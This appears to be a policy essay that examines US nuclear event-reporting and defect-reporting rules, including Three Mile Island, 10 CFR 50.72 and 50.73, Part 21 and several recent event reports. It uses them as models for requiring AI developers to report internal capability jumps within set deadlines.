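# Nuclear event and defect reporting rules as templates for timed reports of AI capability jumps

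## Why nuclear plants report events by deadline, and why AI developers might

Companies that run US nuclear power plants must report certain events to a federal regulator by fixed deadlines, the shortest of which is one hour. They and their suppliers must also report safety defects, on separate deadlines. Most of these duties took shape between 1974 and 1983, a period that included the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. They could help people drafting AI rules decide who outside a company should be told, and by when, if its staff test an unreleased model and find that it can do much more than they expected.

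A nuclear plant operator reports departures from the safe condition its licence requires, such as a leak or a failed pump. An AI developer reporting a sharp improvement in its model would usually be reporting something it was trying to achieve. No licence sets a level of capability for the model to depart from, and the people who find the improvement will probably see it as good news.

An internal capability jump is an unusually large gain in what a developer's AI system can do, found inside the company and often before release. It can matter before any customer sees the model because of internal deployment, which is the developer's use of a model for its own work, whether or not it ever releases the model. Automated AI research, in which AI systems do the work of developing AI, raises the most pressing questions about timing. The systems might write training code, for example, or design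 and run experiments. A company that starts using a new model for this work within a day may have a still stronger one sooner than anybody planned, and a duty to report at release would miss both the jump and the internal use that followed.

If a government required quarterly reports instead, a finding would go unreported for about six and a half weeks on average, and for three months if it was made the day after a filing. Starting the deadline at the finding removes that wait, leaving the time the rule allows and the time staff take to recognise what they have found. Recognition was the harder part at Three Mile Island. Periodic reports still have the advantage of arriving whether or not staff judged an event worth reporting.

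### The regulator and its licensees

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects civilian nuclear plants. Congress created it in 1974 through the same statute that abolished the older Atomic Energy Commission, outlined in ELR's *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974*. A licensee is a company that holds an NRC licence, here usually a plant operator. Each plant's licence contains technical specifications, which are limits and test requirements. Some are safety limits that the reactor must not exceed. Others are conditions for running the reactor, and an operator that cannot meet them must begin shutting it down.

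These limits are based on the plant's safety functions, which its equipment and staff must always be able to perform. The NRC's *Notification of Significant Events* (1980) lists these as shutting the reactor down and keeping it safely shut down, removing the heat that remains afterwards, and limiting the release of radioactive material. Nuclear fuel continues to produce heat through radioactive decay after the chain reaction stops, so the core can be wrecked hours after a successful shutdown if that heat isn't removed.

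"Something has gone wrong" therefore has a fairly definite meaning at a nuclear plant, and the operator and the regulator agreed on most of it in advance. Anyone writing a rule for AI capabilities first has to define what counts as something going wrong.

### A duty on directors and suppliers, 1974 to 1977

Congress put one reporting duty into the 1974 Act itself. Section 206 covers directors and responsible officers of firms that build, own or operate a licensed facility, or supply its components. They must notify the NRC immediately if they obtain information "reasonably indicating" that the facility or a component breaks a rule relating to a substantial safety hazard, or contains a defect that could create one. They need not do so if they know the NRC has already been adequately informed. The duty falls on individuals as well as firms, and it covers suppliers that hold no licence. According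 to the NRC's Federal Register notice of 6 June 1977, Congress had wanted an effective means to "anticipate problems before the event."

That notice turned section 206 into a working regulation, Part 21 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR). The NRC replaced "immediately" with a deadline of two days after learning of the defect or noncompliance for a notification, and five days for a written report. It also required firms to adopt internal procedures for informing their directors and officers of such findings, so that they could report them. A director or officer faced a penalty of up to $5,000 for each deliberate failure to notify. Commissioner Victor Gilinsky wanted to bar firms from reimbursing those penalties because he thought reimbursement would undermine the personal responsibility Congress had intended. The majority left the matter to state law and expected bad publicity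 to be a major incentive either way.

In its 1977 notice, the NRC defined Part 21's central term, "substantial safety hazard", as a major reduction in the protection of public health and safety. It gave some criteria but said it lacked the experience to be more precise, and it described the rule as an initial effort that it expected to revise. The drafter of a first rule on AI capabilities would have much the same difficulty defining the trigger, meaning the event or finding that makes a report due. The notice is reasonable evidence that a regulator can start with a rough trigger, but it is not evidence that a rough trigger catches what it should.

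### What was slow at Three Mile Island

At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the main feedwater pumps stopped at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, which Metropolitan Edison operated. The reactor shut itself down within seconds, as designed. A relief valve opened to release pressure but then failed to close, and cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours. The control panel showed the valve as shut because the indicator followed the electrical signal sent to the valve, not the valve's position. The operators, misled by the water level, thought the system was too full and cut back the emergency water supply. The water in the core boiled down until it exposed the fuel. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, in *The Need for Change* (1979), found severe damage to the plant, a probable cost of $1 billion to $2 billion or more, and a negligible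 effect on people's physical health.

The NRC learned of the accident late. According to the draft chronology in Bernero (1979), *Task No. 5 Chronology and Status*, the company declared a site emergency at 6:50 a.m. and called the state emergency agency at 7:02. At 7:10 it began trying to reach the NRC's regional office, whose duty officer was on his way to work. The office got the message when its switchboard opened at 7:45, 55 minutes after the company declared the emergency and three and three-quarter hours after the accident began.

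A longer inquiry showed that a prompt call would have solved only part of the problem. Harpster, Moseley and colleagues (1981), in *Investigation into Information Flow During the Accident at Three Mile Island*, traced what each person on site knew and when the NRC heard of it. Between 8 and 9 a.m., technicians measured temperatures of up to 2,620°F inside the core. The NRC first asked for such readings a little after noon. At 4:10 p.m. a supervisor replied that they were unavailable because the computer was printing question marks, which indicated a fault in the sensor or the computer. He did not mention that the computer also printed question marks when a temperature was above its range. At about 4:30, according to Bernero's chronology, NRC officials were telling one of the commissioners that the core might not be covered by water and that they knew too little to recommend anything. Less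 than half an hour later, an NRC inspector passed on the company's view that the core was covered.

Harpster and colleagues concluded that nobody had intentionally withheld information from the NRC. They put most of the blame on the lack of an effective on-site system for collecting, evaluating and passing on information, and the rest on the staff's failure to understand what the plant was doing. They also judged the reporting requirements at the time "not sufficiently specific", and recommended against citing the company for failure to report. They gave different reasons for this recommendation, including that the requirements were too vague to support a citation and that the company had arguably met them.

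Their remedy was to name the specific events and instrument readings that an operator must report in their own right, along with its assessment of each. They also wanted operators to report plant behaviour that staff did not understand. This last requirement seems the most useful for AI. On the morning of the accident, people doubted some of the temperature readings because they were so high. People may likewise doubt an AI test score far above forecast, since a bug in the test or leaked answers could also explain it. Often the doubt will be justified, but a developer that reports only once it is sure will sometimes report very late.

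The President's Commission also described a warning from a senior engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had supplied the plant's nuclear steam system. Thirteen months before Three Mile Island, when Part 21 was already in force, he wrote a memorandum urging the company to send out clear instructions, because operators in an earlier, similar accident had mistakenly turned off the emergency cooling. No new instructions followed. The commission thought this was typical of an industry in which people raised and even studied safety issues without resolving them. It did not expect more regulation to be enough, because it found that the industry and the NRC had come to equate compliance with safety. A reporting rule for AI could fail in the same way if developers file reports on time but nobody acts on them.

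### One hour, twelve events

After the accident, the NRC installed a dedicated telephone in every control room that rang at the NRC Operations Center when anyone picked it up. It also sent licensees bulletins and letters asking them to call within one hour whenever a reactor was not in a controlled or expected condition. The letters were not binding, and several times licensees did not report significant events immediately. The NRC also had not described in enough detail which events to report. It therefore issued a binding rule, 10 CFR 50.72, on 29 February 1980, which took effect the same day without prior public comment.

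The rule gave licensees one hour to telephone about any of twelve types of event:

- an event that set off any part of the emergency plan
- the exceeding of a safety limit
- a plant not in a controlled or expected condition
- an act threatening the plant, its staff or its nuclear material, including sabotage
- a shutdown that the technical specifications required
- a human error or faulty procedure that could by itself defeat a safety function
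- the activation of emergency safety systems
- an accidental or uncontrolled radioactive release
- a death, or an injury needing hospital treatment
- serious radioactive contamination of a person
- an incident already reportable under the NRC's radiation rules
- a strike by operators or guards

For the first four the licensee also had to keep the line open until the NRC agreed to close it.

A reporting clock needs a starting point as well as a deadline. Part 21 started the clock when a responsible person learned of the defect, while the 1980 rule counted one hour from when the event occurred. At Three Mile Island those two moments were hours apart. The valve stuck open within the first minute, and when the staff closed off the leak at about 6:19 a.m., they still didn't grasp how much water they had lost. The gap could be even wider for a capability jump, because a model may gain an ability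 in training weeks before anyone tests for it.

### The present pair of rules, 1983

Within a few years the NRC was receiving many reports it could not use. The notice that DeYoung (1983) sent to Congress describes required calls about a worker with chest pains who went to hospital and a radiation monitor whose reading rose a few percent while levels stayed 100,000 times below the limit. This is over-reporting, which means reporting events that need no action and teach the regulator little. The NRC dropped such items from its reporting requirements and narrowed others.

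The NRC proposed making a radioactive release reportable if it led to the evacuation of a building. Ten of the twenty comment letters objected. Many pointed out that small spills often clear a room for a while, and the objectors feared that the rule would make staff reluctant to evacuate. The NRC narrowed the rule to events that significantly hampered staff in work needed for safe operation. Most of the letters came from utilities, which had an interest in fewer reports, but the objection holds anyway, because people have a reason to skip a precaution that triggers a report. An AI rule that made running a dangerous-capability test reportable, rather than its result, would likewise give developers a reason not to test.

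The NRC also set separate deadlines for more and less urgent events. The deadline stayed at one hour for declared emergencies and events that could grow into one. Stello (1983), in *CRGR Meeting Number 32 Agenda Modification*, had circulated a draft that February that allowed only 15 minutes for the three more serious of the four classes of emergency. The final rule allowed an hour for these too, because the NRC did not want to interfere with operators in the first critical minutes of an accident. For less urgent events, including most sudden reactor shutdowns, it allowed four hours. It reasoned that within four hours the details would still be fresh, and the people involved would probably make the call themselves instead of leaving it to a later shift.

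A telephone call made that early cannot explain much, so a companion rule, 10 CFR 50.73, required a detailed written licensee event report (LER) within 30 days of discovering the event. The Federal Register notice *Licensee Event Report System* (1983) describes the reports' purpose as engineering studies to find trends across plants and spot the precursors of accidents. Both rules took effect on 1 January 1984 and remain the core of the system, but the deadlines are now one, four or eight hours for the call and 60 days for the written report. The NRC's *Regulatory Analysis for the Proposed Rule* describes a plan to remove six of the telephone requirements.

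The NRC left the collection of equipment reliability data to the industry. Plants had been sharing this data through a voluntary scheme, but few utilities took much part, and the NRC had considered making it compulsory. In 1981 the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body, took over the scheme and promised to check utilities' participation when it audited them. The NRC then dropped its plan, but warned that it might return to rulemaking if the scheme did not reach a satisfactory level in a reasonable time.

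## Reports by reactor operators within hours and within 60 days

When something goes wrong at a US nuclear plant, the licensee first reports it by telephone under 10 CFR 50.72. The shift manager usually decides whether to call, using a plant procedure that lists the reportable events. An officer at the NRC Operations Center takes the call and must judge independently whether the reactor is safe and likely to stay safe. According to the NRC's *General Electric Advanced Technology Manual*, a training text, the agency needs these notifications because it may have to act at once to protect the public, or may have to respond to public concern with accurate information. The need to respond to public concern explains a few reporting criteria that have little to do with the state of the reactor.

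Operators must file a written report within 60 days under 10 CFR 50.73. This rule overlaps heavily with the one requiring a call within hours, but some events require only the call and others only the written report.

### From the first hour to the eighth

The operators on shift must first decide whether there is an emergency. Every plant has an emergency plan with four classes, which are, from least to most serious, unusual event, alert, site area emergency and general emergency. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors* requires a licensee that declares any of these to call the NRC immediately after telling state or local agencies, and no later than an hour after the declaration. Within an hour of declaring an alert or anything more serious, the licensee must also turn on a data link that sends the NRC live readings such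 as reactor pressure and radiation levels.

Hope Creek, a nuclear plant in New Jersey, lost outside power at 2:09 a.m. on 23 February 2026, and its protection system shut down, or "tripped", the reactor. According to the NRC's *Event Notification Report for February 24, 2026* (2026), the licensee declared an unusual event at 2:29 because the plant's vital circuits had been without outside power for more than 15 minutes. It called the NRC at 3:02, and the NRC alerted the Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency. The licensee ended the emergency at 1:40 p.m. and reported this 12 minutes later.

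The hour runs from the declaration, so at Hope Creek it would have expired at 3:29, not 3:09. A shift that is slow to classify an emergency therefore has a later deadline for the call, but the NRC tells licensees not to delay a declaration. If a licensee realises only after the danger has passed that it should have declared an emergency, the NRC accepts a call within an hour of that discovery.

The only event outside the emergency plan with a one-hour deadline is an emergency departure from the plant's technical specifications. Another NRC rule, 10 CFR 50.54(x), allows this when operators must act immediately to protect the public and can see no permitted action that would protect it as well. They do not need the NRC's approval first, but they must call the agency within an hour.

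Everything else must be reported within four or eight hours. The criteria fall into three kinds, though the NRC does not sort them this way. Some depend on actions, mostly by equipment, that anyone in the control room can observe. Others depend on someone's judgement of how bad a condition is, and one depends on attention from outside the plant.

| Deadline for the call | What the licensee must report | Kind of trigger | Written report too? |
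|---|---|---|---|
| One hour from declaration | Declaration of any emergency class | Judgement, often against preset levels | Not for the declaration itself |
| One hour | Emergency departure from the technical specifications | Observable action | Yes |
| Four hours | Start of a shutdown that the technical specifications require | Observable action | Only if the plant completes the shutdown |
| Four hours | Emergency cooling water entering the reactor's coolant system, or a valid signal that should have sent it there | Observable action | Usually |
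| Four hours | A trip while the reactor is critical (sustaining a chain reaction) | Observable action | Yes |
| Four hours | A planned news release, or notice to another government agency, about health, safety or the environment | Outside attention | No |
| Eight hours | The plant or its main safety barriers "seriously degraded" | Judgement | Yes |
| Eight hours | An "unanalyzed condition" that significantly degrades safety | Judgement | Yes |
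| Eight hours | Valid activation of other listed safety systems, such as emergency diesel generators | Observable action | Yes |
| Eight hours | A condition that could have prevented a safety function at the time of discovery | Judgement | Yes |
| Eight hours | Taking a radioactively contaminated person to an outside medical facility | Observable action | No |
| Eight hours | Major loss of the ability to assess an emergency, respond off site or communicate | Judgement | No |

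Licensees must call "as soon as practical", so the stated hours are an upper limit. One call can cover several criteria. For example, the NRC's *Event Notification Report for February 17, 2026* (2026) describes a reactor that operators tripped by hand after losing two pumps. The licensee cited two four-hour criteria and one eight-hour criterion together.

After the first call, the licensee must keep reporting throughout the event. It must immediately report any worsening of the plant's condition, any change of emergency class and the end of the emergency. It must also report the results of its assessments, how well its protective measures are working, and "information related to plant behavior that is not understood". If the NRC asks, it must keep the line open.

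The inquiry into information flow at Three Mile Island recommended reporting behaviour that staff did not understand. The present rule requires such reports only when another criterion has already made a call due. The 1980 rule required a report whenever a plant was "not in a controlled or expected condition", but the present list has no such entry. The closest is the "unanalyzed condition", which counts only if it significantly degrades safety, so staff need not call about something strange that seems harmless.

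### How the NRC reads the criteria

The NRC interprets each criterion in a handbook, NUREG-1022, whose main text, *Event Report Guidelines 10 CFR 50.72 and 50.73*, came out in January 2013. It is not legally binding, but it sets out what NRC staff will accept. For most of the observable triggers, it notes that the event should be apparent when it occurs, so a licensee has little excuse for a late call.

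Even these triggers need some interpretation. An activation is valid if operators start it on purpose or a real condition in the plant causes it. For example, the activation of an emergency diesel generator is valid if it starts because a safety circuit has lost voltage. If a failed relay starts it while the voltage is normal, the activation is invalid and usually needs no call. The exception is a trip of a critical reactor, which the licensee must report regardless of the cause.

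The NRC also exempts activations that are part of a planned sequence, but it reads "planned" narrowly. A licensee need not report a manual reactor trip that is the final step of a shutdown procedure. At one plant, two pumps that circulate water through the reactor stopped, and operators tripped the reactor manually, as a written procedure required. The licensee called the NRC but later withdrew the notification, believing the event was not reportable. NRC staff disagreed because the trip was an unplanned response to the pump failure.

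In another of the NRC's examples, a maintenance crew knew that a temporary electrical connection might slip and activate several systems. The crew noted the risk in the work request, and the operators knew of it before the work began. The connection did slip, and the licensee had to submit a written report because staff had considered the activations possible but had not definitely expected them. An AI rule that exempts planned gains would need a similar limit, since a developer hopes for nearly every improvement it gets.

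The licensee must report within four hours when a valid signal causes, or "should have" caused, emergency cooling water to enter the reactor coolant system. Operators therefore cannot remove the duty to report by locking the pumps off.

A required shutdown becomes reportable when operators begin to reduce power. At one plant a battery charger failed, and the technical specifications gave staff two hours to fix it or start shutting down. They missed the limit and began reducing power, then finished the repair while the reactor was still at 96 percent. The plant had to report this by phone but not in writing. A licensee doesn't have to make either report if it chooses to shut down for a repair it could have finished within the time limit with the reactor running.

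#### Judgements about safety

"Seriously degraded" mainly concerns the three barriers between the radioactive material and the public: the metal cladding around the fuel, the boundary of the reactor's cooling system, and the containment building. In one NRC example, reactor staff had estimated from radioactivity readings that 6 to 12 fuel rods had failed, but inspectors found about 300 failed rods, spread over 136 of the 157 fuel assemblies. The event was reportable partly because the failures exceeded expected values. This is one of the few nuclear criteria that compare a result with a forecast, which a rule on capability jumps would probably also have to do.

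An "unanalyzed condition" is one that the plant's safety analysis did not cover. Taken literally, this definition would include many trivial combinations of equipment out of service for testing or repair. The NRC therefore wants reports only when the items have related functions or when the combination significantly compromises safety. For example, a licensee must report missing fire barriers that leave two duplicate shutdown systems without the required separation, but not a missing fire wrap on one system if the other is safely separated in a different fire area.

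A condition counts as a lost safety function if staff would reasonably expect it to prevent that function. Suppose a standby pump seizes in a test because someone used the wrong lubricant, and staff then find the same lubricant in the backup pump. The licensee must report this because the backup probably would have failed too if it had been needed. A licensee doesn't have to report the failure of a single component if duplicate equipment in the same system was working.

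Licensees can misuse that exception, or at least read it too favorably to themselves. During tests at one reactor, one of the control rods that operators insert to stop the chain reaction stuck. Further tests found three more rods that would not go in and eleven that went in only after a delay. The licensee treated each as an independent, random failure and concluded that none was reportable. In fact, oil had contaminated the air supply to the valves that release the rods. The NRC used the case in a 1985 notice to warn licensees that several failures among duplicate components are reason enough to report, even if nobody knows the cause.

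The NRC declined to set a number of failed warning sirens that would count as a "major loss" of emergency capability. Losing 10 percent of them in a crowded district may matter more than losing half in a sparsely populated one, so the NRC expects each licensee to set a threshold for its own area. But it said licensees should report if they cannot alert a large part of the nearby population for more than an hour. In 2014 it moved closer to fixed thresholds with a supplement to the handbook, *Event Report Guidelines 10 CFR 50.72(b)(3)(xiii)*, in which it acknowledged how much of its guidance depended on engineering judgement and endorsed an industry document of "reportable action levels".

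#### Attention from outside

The news-release criterion exists so that the NRC is not caught unprepared. The four hours start when an authorized person approves a plan to tell the press or another government agency, or when the licensee tells them, whichever comes first. The NRC asks licensees to call before the release goes out if they can, because reporters usually contact the NRC's press officers soon afterwards.

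The subject still has to concern health, safety or the environment. When a man drowned while fishing in a plant's discharge canal, the licensee needed to call the NRC because it had notified the police and the coast guard and let reporters onto the site. The NRC also wants a call when a licensee notifies wildlife agencies about an endangered sea turtle in its water intake, because the NRC has its own duties towards endangered species. It does not want a call about five gallons of spilled diesel fuel that staff have cleaned up, even if the licensee told four other agencies.

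This kind of trigger is easy to apply, since a press office knows when it has approved a statement. But it depends on the licensee deciding to tell someone else. If the licensee tells nobody, the NRC has to rely on the other criteria.

### When the clock starts

The deadlines in 50.72 run from the time an event occurs, because the NRC expects most such events to still be going on when the licensee calls. If an event was already over when the licensee found it, the clock runs from discovery. The 60-day clock in 50.73 always runs from discovery.

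The NRC's general position is that discovery happens when somebody first sees the problem. If a technician notices a fault and an engineer reviews it later, the clock starts when the technician notices it. Slow internal review uses up the time available to report, which gives the licensee a reason to pass findings to decision-makers quickly.

Staff may need to study some conditions before they know whether to report them. In the 2013 handbook, the NRC allowed for this but set no fixed time limit. It asked licensees to work at a pace that matched the issue's importance to safety, and to report once they no longer had a reasonable expectation that the equipment would work, or once "significant doubts" arose.

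In September 2024 the NRC moved the start of the reporting clock later for the "seriously degraded" and "unanalyzed condition" criteria. The clock starts at discovery. Under the second supplement to NUREG-1022, if a condition is plainly serious, discovery is still when it occurs or someone finds it. If staff need further evaluation to tell whether it is serious, discovery is when they complete the evaluation that confirms the condition. If a first analysis finds no problem and a later one does, the clock starts with the later one. The NRC made this change because counting from occurrence could lead to more notifications that licensees then withdrew, which burdened both licensees and the NRC.

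The handbook's two editions treat the same example differently. Staff at a shut-down plant tested fuel assemblies for leaks and found four confirmed leaks and twelve possible ones. In the 2013 version, the licensee called the NRC because the damage seemed widespread. Further tests showed that radioactive material trapped in surface deposits had caused the twelve doubtful readings, and the licensee withdrew the notification, which the NRC thought appropriate. In the 2024 version, the licensee need not call while it is still analysing the results, and it never has to call because the analysis finds no serious damage.

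The change avoids a call and a withdrawal, but the NRC loses its early warning when the suspicion turns out to be right. Under the supplement, the evaluation also has no time limit, though its pace should suit the potential importance for safety. A delay probably does little harm when the concern is fuel in a cold, shut-down reactor. It could do more harm at an AI company that was checking a surprising test result while its staff were already using the model to build the next one.

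### Doubtful cases and retractions

In the 2013 handbook, the NRC repeated its policy from a 1983 notice that a licensee using engineering judgement should report if it doubts whether it has to. The 2024 supplement replaced that part of the handbook and left this statement out, although the NRC still quotes another passage from the same notice. The NRC's training manual, also from 2013, describes reporting in unclear cases as the general practice of shift staff.

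Some licensees thought they did not need to call if they had already discussed an event with the NRC's resident inspector, who works at the plant, or if the inspector had found the problem. The NRC rejects both arguments because the rules require a report through a particular channel. Discussing an event with the inspector does not notify the Operations Center or enter the event in the database.

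Another rule, 10 CFR 50.9, covers important information that no other reporting requirement captures. A licensee has two working days to report anything it has identified as having a significant implication for public health and safety. The NRC said in 1987 that a licensee "cannot evade the rule by never 'finding' information to be significant". The work a licensee does to evaluate the information can show that it thought the information mattered.

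If a licensee reports an event and later concludes that it did not have to, it may retract the report by calling the Operations Center again and explaining why. The NRC sets no time limit but expects the call soon after the engineering or management review that usually prompts it. If the licensee first declared equipment unable to do its job but later decides otherwise, it should explain why the equipment was able to do its job all along. Repairing the equipment afterwards is not grounds for a retraction.

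When a licensee retracts a notification, the NRC keeps the original in its database together with the retraction. *Event Notification Report for May 26, 2024* (2024) still contains a call from the South Texas plant, under a banner stating that the event "has been retracted". The entry was 18 days old at its last update. Retraction makes early reporting easier for licensees to accept, since a mistaken call need not stand as an admission that something reportable happened. Keeping the entry lets other people see what worried the staff at the time. When a licensee cancels a written report by letter, by contrast, the NRC files the letter with the report but deletes the report from its database.

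### The written report

Under 10 CFR 50.73, a licensee has 60 days after discovering an event to submit a licensee event report (LER). It must report an event that occurred up to three years before discovery, even if the reactor was shut down at the time and however minor the component that started it. The same three-year limit applies to telephone calls about non-emergency events, but it matters more for LERs because many old problems don't require a call.

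The rules for calls and written reports differ most clearly in their wording on safety functions. A licensee must call the NRC if a condition "at the time of discovery could have prevented" a function such as removing heat. The rule for written reports omits "at the time of discovery", so it covers a condition that "could have prevented" the function at any time in the past three years. During a routine shutdown at one plant, staff found that contaminated hydraulic fluid was making the valves on the main steam lines close too slowly. The licensee did not have to call, because the reactor no longer needed those valves, but it had to file a written report because they might have failed while the reactor was running.

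The written rule also covers more kinds of events. Licensees must report operation that the technical specifications prohibited, with exceptions for administrative lapses and for late tests that the equipment then passed. They must also report any single cause that disabled duplicate equipment, radioactive releases above set concentrations, and most invalid activations of safety systems. They may report these invalid activations by telephone within the 60 days instead of in writing, as the Hatch plant in Georgia apparently did. The NRC's *Event Notification Report for July 24, 2026* (2026) includes a call from the plant on 22 July about an event on 25 May, 58 days earlier.

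Whether a plant exceeded its limits depends on how long the equipment was out of order, which often nobody knows. The NRC therefore uses a presumption about when the equipment broke. If staff run a required test on time and the equipment fails, they may assume that it broke at the moment of the test unless they have firm evidence that it broke earlier. If they run the test late, they must assume that it broke when the test was due, so a licensee cannot improve its position by testing late. An AI rule could use the same presumption, because a developer that tests a model late will seldom know when the model gained an ability.

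In one example, a standby component was allowed to be out of service for seven days, plus eight hours to shut down. A timely test found it broken, and records showed that workers had assembled it wrongly 30 days before. The records were firm evidence that the fault had lasted longer than allowed, so the licensee had to report it even if it fixed the fault at once.

An LER must contain:

- a short abstract of the event
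- a narrative with dates and times, the state of the plant beforehand, what failed and how staff found out
- the cause of each equipment failure or human error, if known
- an assessment of the safety consequences, including whether other equipment could have done the same job
- the corrective actions planned, including any to make a repeat less likely
- earlier similar events at the same plant that the licensee knows of
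- the name and telephone number of someone who can explain more

The narrative must be clear to a reader who knows nuclear plants in general but not the particular plant. The NRC asks licensees to describe what the operators saw, understood and misunderstood. It also tells them to give reasons if they say an event was insignificant for public safety. The form gives an official estimate of 80 hours of work per report.

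The words "if known" let a licensee meet the deadline before it has found the cause. The licensee should then describe the investigation it still plans, and submit a supplement if the results would significantly change a reader's view of the event or if the licensee substantially changes its corrective actions. A revised report has to be complete in itself, because it replaces the earlier one. The NRC can also demand further information about an unusually complex or significant event. Supplements can take months. STP Nuclear Operating Company, which runs the South Texas plant, submitted its *Supplement to Condition Prohibited by Technical Specifications* (2025) 140 days after the report it updated.

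### A reactor trip at South Texas, June 2026

Unit 2 of the South Texas plant was running at full power at 11:20 p.m. on 17 June 2026 when fire alarms and water-flow readings at one of its main transformers started a fire pump. An operator found no smoke or fire and shut off the water spraying the transformer. At 11:25 protective equipment locked out the auxiliary transformer and both main transformers, and the reactor tripped. Within a minute, two emergency diesel generators and the pumps that supply backup water to the steam generators, which carry heat away from the reactor, had started. These times come from the LER on the event, the STP Nuclear Operating Company's *Unplanned Automatic Reactor Trip and Turbine Trip* (2026).

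The company had until 3:25 a.m. to call. It completed the call at 1:38, two hours and 13 minutes after the trip, and reported a four-hour, non-emergency event. The NRC now knew that the protection system had shut down a critical reactor. By then the staff had restored power to several of the plant's circuits but did not know why the transformers had locked out. It is normal not to know the cause when a call is made so early. In the NRC's *Event Notification Report for April 24, 2026* (2026), another licensee described the cause of a trip the day before as under investigation.

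About two hours after the call, at 3:44 a.m., the water in one steam generator fell too low after operators restarted a large coolant pump, and the backup supply activated again. At 4:51, maintenance staff found a short circuit in the heat-sensing wire at the transformer. In the LER, the company describes this as "indicating a true thermal condition or fire" and dates the condition to 11:20 p.m. The first alarm may have been genuine, although the operator had seen no fire. The company mentions only the 1:38 call in the LER, so readers can't tell from it when the NRC learned of either development.

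The company submitted the LER on 13 August, 57 days after the trip. It gave the NRC a detailed log of the night and an assessment of the consequences. The event had released no radioactivity off site, hurt nobody and damaged no other safety equipment. The company attributed the second activation to operators who had failed to control the water level. The company promised more training for shift managers and senior operators, improvement plans for operators below standard, and regular reviews of crew staffing and overtime.

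The LER has much less on the trip itself. STP Nuclear Operating Company had replaced the damaged wire and some degraded transformer parts, but wrote that an investigation of the cause was "planned" and promised the results in a supplement by 24 September, 99 days after the event. Its summary also calls the water spray "spurious", without reconciling this with the wire that pointed to real heat. Within the 60-day deadline, the company had produced a good account of how the plant and its operators behaved, but almost nothing on why the transformers failed.

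The list of earlier similar events may be the most useful part of the LER for the NRC. It includes two automatic trips of the same reactor, one in 2024 and one in 2025, the second caused by a main transformer lockout. The second was apparently the trip described in the NRC's *Event Notification Report for November 21, 2025* (2025). The company reported that trip three hours and 45 minutes after it happened. If they are the same trip, transformer lockouts had shut down the reactor twice in seven months, and the NRC had grounds to ask whether the company had found the right cause the first time.

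## Defect reports by suppliers and operators

An event report describes what happened at one plant. If a faulty part caused the event, other plants may use the same part, and its supplier may be the only company that knows which plants. The NRC's defect rule, Part 21, requires suppliers to pass that knowledge on. The rule also applies to plant operators, though they can satisfy it through the event reports they already make.

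Suppliers opened 13 of the 22 new cases for 2025 in the NRC's public log, *Part 21 Reports*, and operators opened the other nine. Most of the cases concern hardware such as relays, valves and circuit breakers, but one operator reported an error in ETAP, an engineering program.

### Deviations and defects

The NRC proposed changes to Part 21 in 2026. In the version in force that June, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Reporting of Defects and Noncompliance* (1977), the duties apply to basic components. At most plants, a basic component is any equipment, or part of it, that the plant needs for at least one of these purposes:

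- keeping the reactor's pressurised cooling system intact
- shutting the reactor down and keeping it safely shut down
- preventing or limiting an accident that could expose people off site to radiation

Safety-related services also count, including design, analysis, testing and consulting, whether the component's supplier or someone else performs them.

A deviation is a departure from the technical requirements in a purchase contract or an approved design. Staff can identify one by comparing the part with the contract or design, without judging whether the deviation is dangerous. A deviation in a delivered basic component is a defect if an evaluation shows that it could create a substantial safety hazard. Such a hazard must involve a loss of safety function and a "major" reduction in public protection, but the rule sets no numerical threshold for "major".

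The definition of a defect also covers some cases that don't depend on a contract, such as any condition involving a basic component that could contribute to exceeding one of the plant's safety limits. Breaches of NRC rules that relate to a substantial safety hazard go through the same steps as deviations.

In 2026, the valve supplier Fisher Controls found a deviation that turned out not to be a defect. According to the NRC's *Event Notification Report for May 18, 2026* (2026), Fisher noticed in February that some steel bar it had bought for valve parts was weaker than the relevant standard allowed. The seller's certificates showed the low figures. The deviation was clear, but its effect on safety depended on the forces each valve had to withstand, so Fisher needed data from its customers. Five plants had orders for the affected material. In May, Fisher tested the parts and concluded that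 they were at least as strong as their designs required, so there was no substantial safety hazard.

A rule with both terms makes firms record and examine small discrepancies without reporting all of them as dangers. It works because staff can compare the part with definite requirements in the contract. A company that trains an AI model usually has no comparable document stating what the model should be unable to do.

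### From discovery to the written report

Every firm under Part 21 must have procedures for evaluating deviations. When an employee notices that a part doesn't match its specification, staff document the deviation under those procedures. The NRC defines "discovery" as "the completion of the documentation first identifying the existence of a deviation" that might be associated with a substantial safety hazard. The firm must evaluate the deviation within 60 days of discovery, or sooner if practicable.

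If the evaluation finds a defect, the firm must inform a director or responsible officer within five working days. A responsible officer is the president, a vice-president or someone else with executive authority over the work. The director or officer must notify the NRC Operations Center within two days of receiving the information and send a written report within 30 days of receiving it.

A firm that finishes its evaluation within the 60 days but uses all the time allowed at each step would follow this timetable:

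| Day | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | The firm completes the document that identifies the deviation |
| 60 | It completes the evaluation and finds a defect |
| 67 | It informs a director or responsible officer |
| 69 | The officer notifies the NRC |
| 97 | The officer sends the written report |

The five working days include a weekend, so they take seven calendar days, and a public holiday would add another. The NRC therefore receives its first notice up to 69 days after discovery, whereas an operator has at most eight hours to call about a serious event. Some of this difference makes sense, because a suspect part in a working plant may never fail, and engineers often have to take it apart to learn what is wrong. But two months is a long time to wait if the same part is already failing elsewhere.

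Under the rule, fax is the preferred method for the first notice, and the sender should telephone to check that it arrived. In the written report, the firm must identify the part and its supplier, describe the hazard, give the date it obtained the information, and state how many of the parts exist and where. It must also describe its corrective action, name who is responsible for it, say how long it will take, and pass on any advice it has given to customers. As with an event report, the firm need include only what it knows by the deadline.

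#### Evaluations that take longer than 60 days

A firm that cannot finish its evaluation in time must send the NRC an interim report by day 60 that describes the deviation and gives the expected completion date. The rule does not limit how late that date can be, so the written report can be due after day 97.

Curtiss-Wright, a supplier of nuclear parts, needed such an extension in 2025. On 7 January Rosemount, a customer, told it that some electrical connectors contained a wire with no connection. Rosemount had tested 122 and found five bad ones. On 7 March, 59 days after the complaint, Curtiss-Wright's *Interim 10 CFR Part 21 Report Regarding Customer Concern* (2025) asked the NRC to approve another 60 days, although Part 21 requires only a completion date and does not mention approval.

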